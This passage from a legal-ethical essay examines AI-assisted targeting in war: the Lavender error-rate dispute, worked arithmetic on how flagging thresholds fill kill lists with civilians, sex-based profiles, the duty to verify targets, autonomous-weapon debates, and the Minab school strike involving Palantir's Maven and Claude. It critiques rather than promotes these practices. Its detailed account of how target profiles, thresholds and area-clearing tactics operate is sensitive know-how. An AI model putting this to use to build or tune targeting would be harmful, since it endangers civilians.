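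The documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, renewed the dispute in September 2026. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence personnel describe in the film widespread use of AI to gather intelligence, much of it faulty. The military replied that Lavender "is not a database of targets approved to strike", as reported in JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*.

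An unnamed military source gave more detail in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. He listed five stages: intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and reassessment if new information arrives. He said that legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan, and that the film's witnesses usually describe only the beginning of the process. The Guardian, which produced the film, rejects that description and says some of the witnesses took part in final authorisation, according to the Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an article hostile to the film.

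The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the filmmakers for not independently verifying the testimony or asking the military to respond before release. The military's account has the same weakness, because it describes the rules without showing how officers applied them. Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate* points out that anonymous testimony still has to be tested against operational records and targeting files. As far as is publicly known, no independent body has seen those files.

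The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to. B.'s 20 seconds cover only his check that the target was a man, not the whole time between the software's output and the bombing. A strike could therefore go through planning, legal review and a commander's approval without anyone reopening the question of whether the man was a fighter. The two sides disagree about whether anyone did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly consistent, and asks whether real analysis followed the software's initial screening.

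In December 2024, the Washington Post published an account by Elizabeth Dwoskin with a different emphasis. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw on it in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of American cadets that discusses Lavender only briefly. They infer that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect", and they read the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

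If they are right, some responsibility shifts from the analysts to the commanders. A commander who accepts a low level of confidence has decided that the army will attack many people it is unsure about. This fits B.'s account of the moving threshold, whether or not the claim about the 20 seconds is true. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have analysed Lavender, go further and conclude that it violates the law of armed conflict. Their interview with the German site netzpolitik.org is titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

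### How a threshold sets the number of innocent people

The number of people wrongly listed depends on the threshold for flagging them. In an invented example, an army screens 500,000 people, of whom 25,000 are fighters. Its software correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 22,500 people, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 475,000, or 4,750 people. Of the 27,250 people on the list, about 17 per cent are not fighters.

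If the software wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others, it lists 14,250 of them, and 39 per cent of the names on the list are wrong.

| Share of non-fighters wrongly flagged | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 22,500 | 2,375 | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 22,500 | 4,750 | 17 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 22,500 | 14,250 | 39 per cent |

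Even a false-flag rate of 1 per cent puts many wrong names on the list, because it applies to a group 19 times as large as the fighters. In a place where half the people were fighters, the same software would list 225,000 fighters and 2,500 others, so only about 1 per cent of the names would be wrong. An error rate measured in one population can therefore be badly misleading in another.

"Accuracy" is an especially misleading measure here. The software classifies 98.6 per cent of the 500,000 people correctly at the 1 per cent setting, and 96.7 per cent at the 3 per cent setting. But a program that listed nobody would classify 95 per cent correctly. Someone told that the software is 97 per cent accurate could easily fail to guess that two in five of the people on its list are innocent.

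In practice, a lower threshold would also catch more fighters. Suppose that the 3 per cent setting found 96 per cent of them instead of 90. The list would gain 1,500 fighters and 9,500 other people, so 86 per cent of the added names would be wrong. A commander who asked only about the whole list would be told that 37 per cent of the names were wrong, and would not learn how much worse the added names were. An army gets those names when it lowers the threshold because it has run out of targets.

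The software's role is to rank people. Whoever sets the threshold decides how far down the ranking the army goes, and therefore roughly how many innocent people it will list, though not which ones. An officer who opens one entry at a time sees a man with a score, but cannot see from the entry that a sixth of such men are not fighters.

Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate is a share of the list, since the staff drew their sample from people the software had already selected. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though not necessarily killed. That estimate is doubtful. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the staff took theirs early in the war, before the threshold changed. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a wider category than having a continuous combat function.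 A clerk in a Hamas ministry could therefore count as a correct identification and still be a civilian whom the army had no right to attack.

How much review can reduce these numbers depends on what the reviewer checks. If a tenth of the 4,750 wrongly listed people in the example were women, the kind of check B. described would clear those 475 and leave 4,275 men. At 20 seconds a name, one person could check the whole list in about 151 hours. Spending an hour on each name might clear far more people, but it would take 27,250 hours. That is a month of ten-hour days for about 90 analysts, which would be hard for an army but possible.

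One of Abraham's sources defended the shorter check. He said an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander, but for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", so the army accepts the margin of error. He had a point, because human targeting also has an error rate, even if nobody measures it. A commander who knows the machine's error rate can at least choose a stricter threshold. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that some mistakes are inevitable in any such system, but criticises the lack of any sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

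But the source was wrong to treat the wrongly listed men as collateral damage. The law lets an army accept some expected harm to bystanders if it is in proportion to the military advantage. A wrongly listed man is the person the army is trying to kill, and an attacker in doubt about him must presume that he is a civilian. Every army knows that some of its targets will be mistakes, and knowing this does not make each mistake a crime. A mistake is much worse when an hour's work would have caught it and the army had time to do that work.

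This objection is largely about outcomes, since it would disappear if the list were perfect. It becomes partly an objection to the process when someone decides in advance how many errors to accept and arranges the work so that nobody will look for them. A wrongly listed man can then complain about more than bad luck, because nobody who decided about him had to find out whether he was a fighter.

### Being male as evidence

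The ban on adverse distinction among protected people covers race, colour, sex, language, religion, political opinion, social origin and similar statuses. Article 36 applies the rule to the conduct of hostilities as well as to the treatment of prisoners and the wounded, and argues that anyone who differentiates on such grounds needs a reasonable and objective justification. The list does not include age, but the note treats it as another ground on which civilians can lose equal protection.

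The obvious defence of a profile that counts men of fighting age as suspects is that it fits the facts. If an armed group has no women, sex is evidence of who its fighters are, and ignoring it would mean suspecting more women for no reason. A defender could add that the army is using sex to find out who is protected, not giving men less protection.

Being a man of fighting age is weaker evidence of being a fighter than it seems. Suppose that half of the 500,000 people in the example are male, and that 125,000 of those are of fighting age. If all 25,000 fighters are in that group, learning that someone is a man of fighting age raises the probability that he is a fighter from 5 to 20 per cent, so four out of five such men are still civilians. Under the same assumption, being a woman rules a person out completely, which makes sex much better evidence for clearing someone than for condemning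 him.

This complicates the reported check of Lavender's targets. A man and a woman might have the same score for the same bad reason, say because each was using an operative's old phone. The officer would spare the woman as an obvious error and approve the man for bombing. It would be perverse to object to sparing her, and dropping the check would have killed more women without saving any men. But it was unfair that the army had a quick test for errors about women and none for errors about men. It could have checked the men too, for instance by finding out who was using the phone.

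The signature Heller considers unlawful, being a man of military age in a dangerous area, is worse because it depends almost entirely on sex and age. The man has done nothing that the law treats as taking part in the fighting. He also cannot get off the list by behaving differently, whereas someone who does not want to be attacked for handling explosives can leave them alone. He could perhaps move away, but if the profile counts frequent changes of address, moving would also count against him.

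The charge of injustice concerns who bears the mistakes as well as how many there are. Two programs might each wrongly list 4,750 people, one spreading them evenly over the population and the other taking them all from the young men of a single district. Those young men could fairly say that the army had put the whole risk of its errors on them. A perfect machine would make no such errors, but an army with an imperfect one cannot answer the charge just by quoting a low overall error rate.

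Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that such patterns will enter autonomous weapons through developers' biases and their choice of training data. It also warns that an operator who does not understand why a system made its recommendation may be unable to spot the error in time. It covers the effects on people of colour and people with disabilities as well as on men and women. A target profile made of proxies like heat, weight or sound does not directly include a person's sex, but it may still work better on some bodies than on others.

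Article 36 extends the charge to soldiers. Lawful targets have no right against attack as such, but they should all have an equal right to protection once they are wounded or surrendering. A weapon that recognised surrender by two raised arms would miss the surrender of a soldier who could lift only one. He would have a complaint under the rule even though he had been a lawful target a minute earlier.

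Taking sex out of the data would not solve the problem. Men and women may use their phones differently or spend time with different people, and software can detect those differences even if the data doesn't record sex. An army that wants to know whether its list is unfair to civilian men has to record people's sex and check what share of civilian men the list wrongly flags.

### Whether human analysts do better

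A defender of profiles can reply that people rely on proxies too. No soldier, analyst or program can observe membership of an armed group directly. A soldier at a checkpoint uses age and sex as proxies when he looks more closely at young men than at old women. Humans also chose the targets for American signature strikes, and human officials reportedly counted dead men as combatants.

The reply refutes the claim that choosing a target by proxy is always wrong. That claim would rule out nearly every attack on an enemy without uniforms. It might also rule out attacks on uniformed soldiers, since a uniform is itself a proxy for membership in an army, though a very good one that armies issue to identify their members.

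People can also be worse at it than machines. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Using a machine does not, however, remove the anger of the people who choose its training data and threshold, and B. himself described officers shouting for more targets.

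Another advantage of software, at least in principle, is that an investigator can rerun a program with one feature changed and see whether the result changes, which she cannot do with an analyst's memory. She could find out exactly how much a change of address added to a man's score. But an outsider would need access to the program, and Article 36 doubts that armies could justify their distinctions while military and corporate secrecy hides the program.

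A human analyst can set a proxy aside when there is an innocent explanation for it. For example, the profile may treat a man as suspicious because he has moved house four times since October, but she may see that each move followed an air strike on his street. She can then look for other kinds of evidence, such as whether he has ever reported to a unit or carried a weapon. That takes time and access to the raw intelligence, and the reported procedure for Lavender gave B. neither. A person who only confirms the sex of someone on a list is using a cruder proxy than the software does.

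Scale also matters. An analyst prejudiced against men from a certain district affects only the cases she handles, and a colleague may disagree with her, whereas a profile immediately applies the same prejudice to every resident. The army can also correct a profile everywhere at once, which is harder with a hundred analysts, but only if someone is looking for the fault.

An army using software that proposes targets can rely on a weak profile without great injustice, as long as it treats a match only as a reason to investigate the person. An autonomous weapon strikes on a match alone, so its profile must be good enough to identify targets without further investigation. No known set of measurements can identify members of an armed group that reliably.

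## Verifying that the chosen person is a lawful target

An army with a weak profile can still avoid attacking civilians if someone checks each match first, and the law of armed conflict makes that check a duty. The duty appears in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the people or things they mean to attack are neither civilian nor specially protected, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack. The duty is also part of customary law, so it binds states that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

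### What the attacker has to do

The word "feasible" was a compromise. According to Sari, one early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain rejected this absolute duty as unrealistic. Belgium's delegate argued that the duty should concern the means an attacker uses rather than the result, and that view prevailed.

An army can therefore kill a civilian without breaching the duty to verify, and can breach it while killing only soldiers. A commander who has everyone on a road shot without looking at them breaks the rule even if they all turn out to be enemy infantry. So an attacker can break the law by how it chose a target, regardless of who died. This still falls short of a process objection, because the purpose of verifying is to avoid mistakes. Any method that reliably found only lawful targets would satisfy the rule, unless the rule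 also requires a human to do the checking, which is disputed.

Feasible steps are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. An attacker may consider the danger to soldiers who would have to go and look, and the other demands on scarce surveillance aircraft. A platoon under fire from the roadside therefore has to do less to check the man with the long object than a headquarters that has been planning its attack for a month. But a commander cannot use ignorance as an excuse if he could have obtained the information. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

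At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria wanted to limit the duty to senior commanders. States now mostly take a broader view. The British military manual assigns responsibility to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. The duty also lasts until the attack. Denmark and Norway hold that putting someone on an approved target list does not fulfil it, and Norway requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify him again.

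### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that he is. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption. The ICRC held in its commentary on the Protocol that even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information, but many lawyers think this unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the person is more likely than not to be a lawful target. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than "mere speculation", and its manual adds that being a man of military age is not enough by itself.

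The choice of standard matters a great deal to an army working from a ranked list. On the invented list, where 39 per cent of the names were wrong, a name picked at random has a 61 per cent chance of belonging to a fighter. That satisfies the Norwegian test but falls far short of reasonable certainty. Only 14 per cent of the names the army added by lowering its threshold belonged to fighters. An officer who knew that figure could not lawfully attack one of those people under any of these standards, but an officer who knew only the average for the whole list might think he could.

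Sari agrees with the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss that no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage of the strike and the risk of misidentification. This makes sense for urgent threats. A sentry who sees a man running at the gate with what may be a bomb cannot wait for the proof that a planner could demand. The view is less attractive when the advantage comes from the target's supposed importance, because a farmer mistaken for a general would then have less protection than one mistaken for a private.

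Whatever the threshold, the attacker must first do everything feasible to verify that the person is a lawful target. If an army has time for another hour of checking, a high score doesn't excuse it from doing that work, which might show that this particular man is a civilian.

### Four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty into four activities. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides what the facts mean in law, and confirms that the person or object about to be struck is the one the information describes. He calls this last step "individuation".

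Suppose an analyst is using targeting software to help decide whether the man on the road is a lawful target. She gathers information by collecting the drone video and his phone's location history. She assesses its reliability by asking how old the phone records are, who else uses the phone, and how often the software mistakes pipes for launchers at dusk. Denmark wants attackers to have several types of information, preferably independent of one another. The analyst may count the video, the phone history and the software's high score as three types, but the score only summarizes the other two.

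The legal question is whether these facts make the man a soldier, a member of an armed group who has a continuous combat function, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. The last step is individuation, in which the crew confirms that the man in its sights is the one the analyst studied and not his brother, who left the same house ten minutes later.

Article 57 expressly states only the legal step. Sari derives the others from the meaning of "verify" and from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to refer to particular people and things, not to classes of them. An army may be right that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle on its screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in the *Dragomir Milošević* case, about the siege of Sarajevo. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges refused to decide whether attacks were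 lawful from the character of the whole zone, and required the status of the people targeted to be established incident by incident.

None of this gives conscripts asleep in a barracks a right to individual consideration. The bomber's crew is attacking a building, so somebody has to verify that the building is still a barracks. If the army moved out last week and refugees moved in, an old file that was correct when it was written is not enough.

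### Why Sari thinks switching on is too early

When a pilot picks out a man on her screen, all four steps can be complete before she fires. An autonomous weapon, by definition, selects its target after someone has activated it. Sari argues that if the duty to verify concerns the particular person or object, nobody can finish verifying at activation, because the weapon has not yet selected one. Verification must then continue until the weapon has identified something to strike, and the weapon has to do part of it.

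He tests this on two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. One is the Harpy, which searches for radars. Its operators complete the legal step before launch, when they decide that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of signals and set how closely a signal must match it. The Harpy does most of the rest in flight by establishing that a particular emitter is a hostile radar. This leaves little to judgement, because the signal it detects is what defines the category. The Harpy also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it need not track a target over time, and it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting.

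The other configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose camera and software recognise types of target. In standard use, the pilot assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari instead imagines such a weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, ranking the targets it finds and distributing its attack among them.

Humans still decide which categories the weapon may attack and how certain a match must be. But the weapon recognises a gun by visual features it has learned, which are only a proxy for what makes the gun a lawful target. It must also track each vehicle until the strike without confusing it with another. And if the weapon adjusts its own profiles as it learns, it partly changes the legal category its operators approved.

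The timing affects other rules too. Nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage without knowing what the weapon will hit and where. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its data back to a human, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, though he thinks AI is not yet good enough to do so. Or it can break off the attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property, which greatly reduces the weapon's military usefulness.

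### Why the Red Cross wants everything settled beforehand

The ICRC reads the same law in almost the opposite way. In its view, humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and may not delegate that judgment to a machine, though machines may carry out technical tasks. Since humans do not intervene after activating the weapon, they must complete every legal assessment beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone switches the weapon on. It compares this with the amended protocol on mines, under which several of the rules on attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

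The person activating an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is possible only if little is likely to change. A weapon set to attack a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship by mistake, but one set to attack the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

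People are the hardest targets to verify, partly because their legal status often depends on their intentions. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy does not. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands may look like one about to shoulder it. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others only as a request to talk. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profiles represent people, but the draft then under discussion at the Geneva talks contained no such ban.

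Sari thinks this position is unstable. If only humans may perform the legal parts of verification, and some of that work cannot happen until the weapon has found a target, then nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it would prohibit only some of these weapons. If the machine may do the work that remains once it has found a target, then it is doing some of the verifying. Sari also finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification to people. In his view, a weapon that does not fire when its confidence falls below a set level is applying the presumption of civilian status, and the question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level.

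The ICRC has a better reply than he allows. A commander can sometimes verify a whole set of objects without examining each one. If she has good evidence that only enemy radars in the area emit a certain signal, she already knows that whatever the Harpy strikes will be a lawful target. The weapon then carries out her judgement when it matches the signal in flight. But this works only when lawful targets alone have the feature that the weapon detects. When the weapon relies on a looser proxy, somebody or something must still find out whether each particular object belongs to the category. Calling that a technical question does not make it legally unimportant, because a machine that tells a launcher from a drainpipe may be settling the fact that determines whether the killing is lawful.

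Sari's textual argument is also weaker than it looks. Article 57 doesn't name the instruments that planners must use, but that doesn't mean the negotiators of 1977 agreed to let an instrument do all the verifying. Even Sari says that if humans could feasibly do some of the checking with more confidence than the machine, then other things being equal they must do it. He would allow a machine to perform all four steps only if it can verify targets well enough to overcome the doubt and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm, for instance when waiting for a human would destroy the military advantage.

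### What each view means for the man on the road

Suppose a commander wants to launch a loitering munition at five o'clock to search until seven for a warm, upright figure carrying something long. In the ICRC's view, she may launch only if she can say beforehand that anyone who might fit this profile will be a lawful target when the munition reaches him. She cannot say this, because a villager may come home with a drainpipe or a soldier may decide to surrender. A better camera would not change this, because she still would not know at launch who will be on the road later.

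On Sari's view, her mistake is instead that she chose a category, people carrying a long object, that the law does not allow an army to attack, so the legal step fails before launch. If she set the munition to find enemy fighters, the category would be lawful, but the munition would have to establish that this man is one, with enough certainty to overcome the presumption that he is a civilian. It would also have to detect whether he surrendered. No known sensor can do this reliably for members of an armed group, so for now that attack would also be unlawful. A machine that could do it might be lawful, and the man could not use Sari's argument to object to it.

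The two views also differ about what happens after launch. Under the continuing duty that Sari describes, an operator with a working video link has a strong reason to look at the man before the munition dives, because looking is feasible. The ICRC also wants effective supervision and the ability to intervene, but it proposes them as one of the limits that a new treaty should set. Neither reading of Article 57 by itself guarantees that any human will consider this man. The ICRC seeks to protect him from such a munition mainly by asking states to ban it.

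The legal question is simpler when software only proposes the man as a target, because people make the decision and can complete all four steps. But each of them may assume that someone else has done so. An analyst may treat the software's score as verified intelligence, and the crew may treat the officer's approval as proof that the man is a fighter, when the crew has confirmed only that he is the man the officer approved.

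### Making people prove that they are protected

An army that can't make its weapon identify lawful targets reliably enough on a road may try to clear civilians from the area instead. It could order everyone to leave the strip between the trench and the village by noon, fence it off, activate the munition at five, and treat anyone still there as hostile.

Armies already reduce risks in a similar way when they mark and fence minefields. Article 36 objects that this puts the burden of proof on the people inside such a "danger zone". It calls the shift subtle and fears that, in the long run, it will weaken the protection of all victims of war.

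The case for clearing an area is that it changes the evidence about anyone found there afterwards. Suppose that 500 people use the strip in the course of a day and 25 of them are fighters. After the warning, 480 stay away, including 10 fighters, so 15 of the remaining 20 people are fighters. The chance that a given person is a fighter has risen from 5 to 75 per cent, and a commander would be wrong to ignore that. But the other five are civilians, who may be too old or ill to leave, may not have heard the order, or may have come back for an animal. The order gives the army a reason to suspect everyone in the strip, but the army still hasn't verified that any of them is a lawful target. The appeals judges refused to let the character of a zone decide the status of the people in it, which counts against treating the warning as a substitute for verification.

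The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians are absent, but its proposals are less open to the same criticism because they would combine that limit with a ban on using such weapons to target people. In a cleared strip, a weapon designed to target only tanks is not designed to select a farmer who stayed behind, though its blast may still kill him. If the weapon is designed to target people, the farmer becomes a target because he did not leave.

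Machine-readable protection raises a similar difficulty. An army could offer its medics radio tags that mark them as protected, so that enemy munitions spare them. As an additional safeguard, the tags might save lives, as a red cross on a sleeve does. But tags can break or be jammed, and medics may reasonably fear that the enemy will use the signal to find them. Fighters could also copy the tags, which would give the enemy a reason to stop trusting the signal.

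A munition that treats the lack of a tag as evidence that someone is a target could attack a medic whose tag has a dead battery. Designers could avoid this by letting a tag count only in a person's favour, but the weapon would still need a reliable way to identify everyone without one, including a soldier who has just decided to surrender.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike shows how seriously verification can fail, because the error remained even after staff had reviewed the target. The case is of little use for assessing profiles of people, because the target was a site and not a named person.

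The Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about its findings comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report from September 2026, which The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times summarise. The casualty figures differ. Bloomberg put the number of children killed at 123, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175.

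The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a legitimate military target, although satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and later gained playgrounds and bright paint. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, and that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

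Officials told Bloomberg that in February 2026, the collapse of negotiations with Iran left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

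Accounts of the AI's role differ. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and that officials thought the mistake probably reflected ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account.

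Sari's four steps help to locate the failure. Information-gathering failed inside the organisation, because the American government had the information it needed but the people choosing targets did not receive it. The legal step may have been sound, since a naval facility is a military objective, but the lawyers were assessing an outdated description of the building. Individuation succeeded only in the narrow sense that the missiles hit the building in the file, since nobody had established that it was still a naval facility.

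The worst failure was in assessing reliability. Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the classification. That might excuse an individual reviewer, but hardly the system that left him with old images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from three sources, who told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. If so, the reviewers did have reason to doubt the classification. The presumption of civilian status also covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, and Article 52 of the Protocol names schools as an example.

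The hardest legal question is whether checking was feasible at that speed. If comparing old and new images took an hour for each site, 1,000 sites would take 1,000 hours, or four ten-hour days for 25 analysts. That is a lot of work at the start of a war, but not impossible for the United States. The Americans were also striking first, so they had more control over the timetable than an army under attack. A commander who could not check every site in time could have left the unchecked ones for later. If he chose a size and date for his own attack that made verification impossible, he can't then claim that it wasn't feasible.

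Staffing choices mattered too. Bloomberg reported that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site. Besides alleging poor verification, the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Its report is not binding.

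Maven's role in the failure is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Both statements may be true, in which case the staff were relying on a check that no one had assigned to the software.

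A source told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. This partly supports Sari's view that machines can do some of the verification, since software could compare images of 1,000 sites far faster than 25 analysts. The software would still need access to the system that holds the analyst's note, and somebody would have to act on its warnings.

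## Whether a decision to kill may be fixed in advance

Even if an army could verify perfectly whom it may attack, somebody would still have to decide whether to attack them. The Israeli legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that this decision must stay open until the strike. They consider autonomous weapons unlawful because the people who launch them decide too early.

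### War as a kind of government

Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to the Geneva talks, begins with the claim that war has changed. Under the Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its armies in 1863, the enemy's citizens were part of the enemy and had to expect the hardships of war. In a struggle between two peoples, nobody owed individuals on the other side any special consideration. Most wars today are between a state and an armed group, often in places where no working government protects the inhabitants. Lieblich holds that a state with so much power over people's lives is partly governing them, and so has some of a government's duties to them.

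A government owes people discretion, which means that an official who holds power under a rule must consider each decision in light of the rule's purpose and the interests of those affected. Lieblich reads this duty into Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" in military operations, and into the human right not to be killed arbitrarily. So officials may not decide cases before they arise. But an autonomous weapon runs on algorithms that people wrote before the launch, and it cannot reflect on whether its rule suits the case in front of it, an ability Lieblich calls metacognition. Whoever launches it therefore decides in advance how the army will treat everyone the weapon encounters. Lieblich concludes that humans must make the final decision whenever lives are at stake, at least until machines have true discretion.

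He thinks discretion matters partly as a matter of respect, because a person deserves to have his own case considered, and partly because nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough to decide them beforehand. The point about respect is a process objection, while the point about foresight is an outcome objection, since it would no longer hold if fixed rules worked as well as discretion.

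The claim about governing power is plausible when a state's drones patrol over people who have no air force and barely a government. Lieblich expected autonomous weapons to be used mostly in such wars. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points to the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where two armies face each other. The claim is harder to apply there, because a Ukrainian brigade does not govern the Russians who are shelling it.

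Lieblich replies that people usually justify killing soldiers by presuming that they are dangerous. That presumption can be wrong in a particular case, so someone has to be able to notice when it is. The law already requires this for soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. Requiring it for every soldier would change the law, because on the usual reading an army may attack soldiers for their status alone, and the treaty's "constant care" refers to sparing civilians.

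He also argues that a state may not treat enemy civilians in ways it would never treat its own. A 1995 European directive gave people the right not to be subject to legally significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as the refusal of a loan. It seems odd to give Europeans this protection and then let a computer kill a foreigner. But the directive did not cover defence or state security, so it doesn't show that European states had rejected automated decisions in war.

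### The rule against fettering

Administrative lawyers say that an official "fetters" his discretion if he applies a fixed policy to every case. Lieblich cites an English case reported in 1971, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*. The ministry could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused to pay. The House of Lords found the policy lawful. An authority that handles many similar applications may adopt a firm rule, as long as it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

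Lieblich's argument needs a stricter doctrine than this one, which lets officials make a rule in advance as long as they do not ignore possible exceptions. By the same standard, a commander could decide at five o'clock to attack enemy fighters on the road, provided that someone could still notice if a case was different. A fighter could make his case different by throwing down his launcher and raising his hands. A munition that recognised surrender would allow for that exception, but not for one its designers had not foreseen.

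Some human practices also violate the doctrine. If B.'s account of Lavender is accurate, officers who checked only that a target was male fettered their discretion about as thoroughly as a machine could have.

### The soldier holding up his trousers

The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them, so an army has discretion even when it knows that its target is lawful. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use this discretion to argue against autonomous weapons, and their argument holds even if the weapons comply with the law better than people do.

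Their main illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected stories of "naked soldiers", enemies whom someone could lawfully have shot but spared because they were doing something like bathing or enjoying the sun. In one story, from the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed man jump out of the enemy trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also wrote that a man holding up his trousers "isn't a 'Fascist'" but visibly a fellow creature. The man had not surrendered and had no legal claim to be spared.

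*Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, a shorter essay by Shany and Shereshevsky, describes the harm the law allows as a ceiling and the harm armies actually do as a floor. Suppose that a company sees 100 enemy soldiers in a month whom it could lawfully attack, and attacks 70. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it found would attack all 100. Shany and Shereshevsky quote Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who had similarly argued that if weapons use all the force the law allows, people will die whom a human might have spared.

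This is a serious worry, but it is an outcome objection, because it is about how many soldiers die. A commander could answer it by programming the weapon to attack only soldiers with heavy weapons, or to stop after 70, since an army does not have to attack everyone the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would be weaker if weapons could hold back as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering might outweigh their argument.

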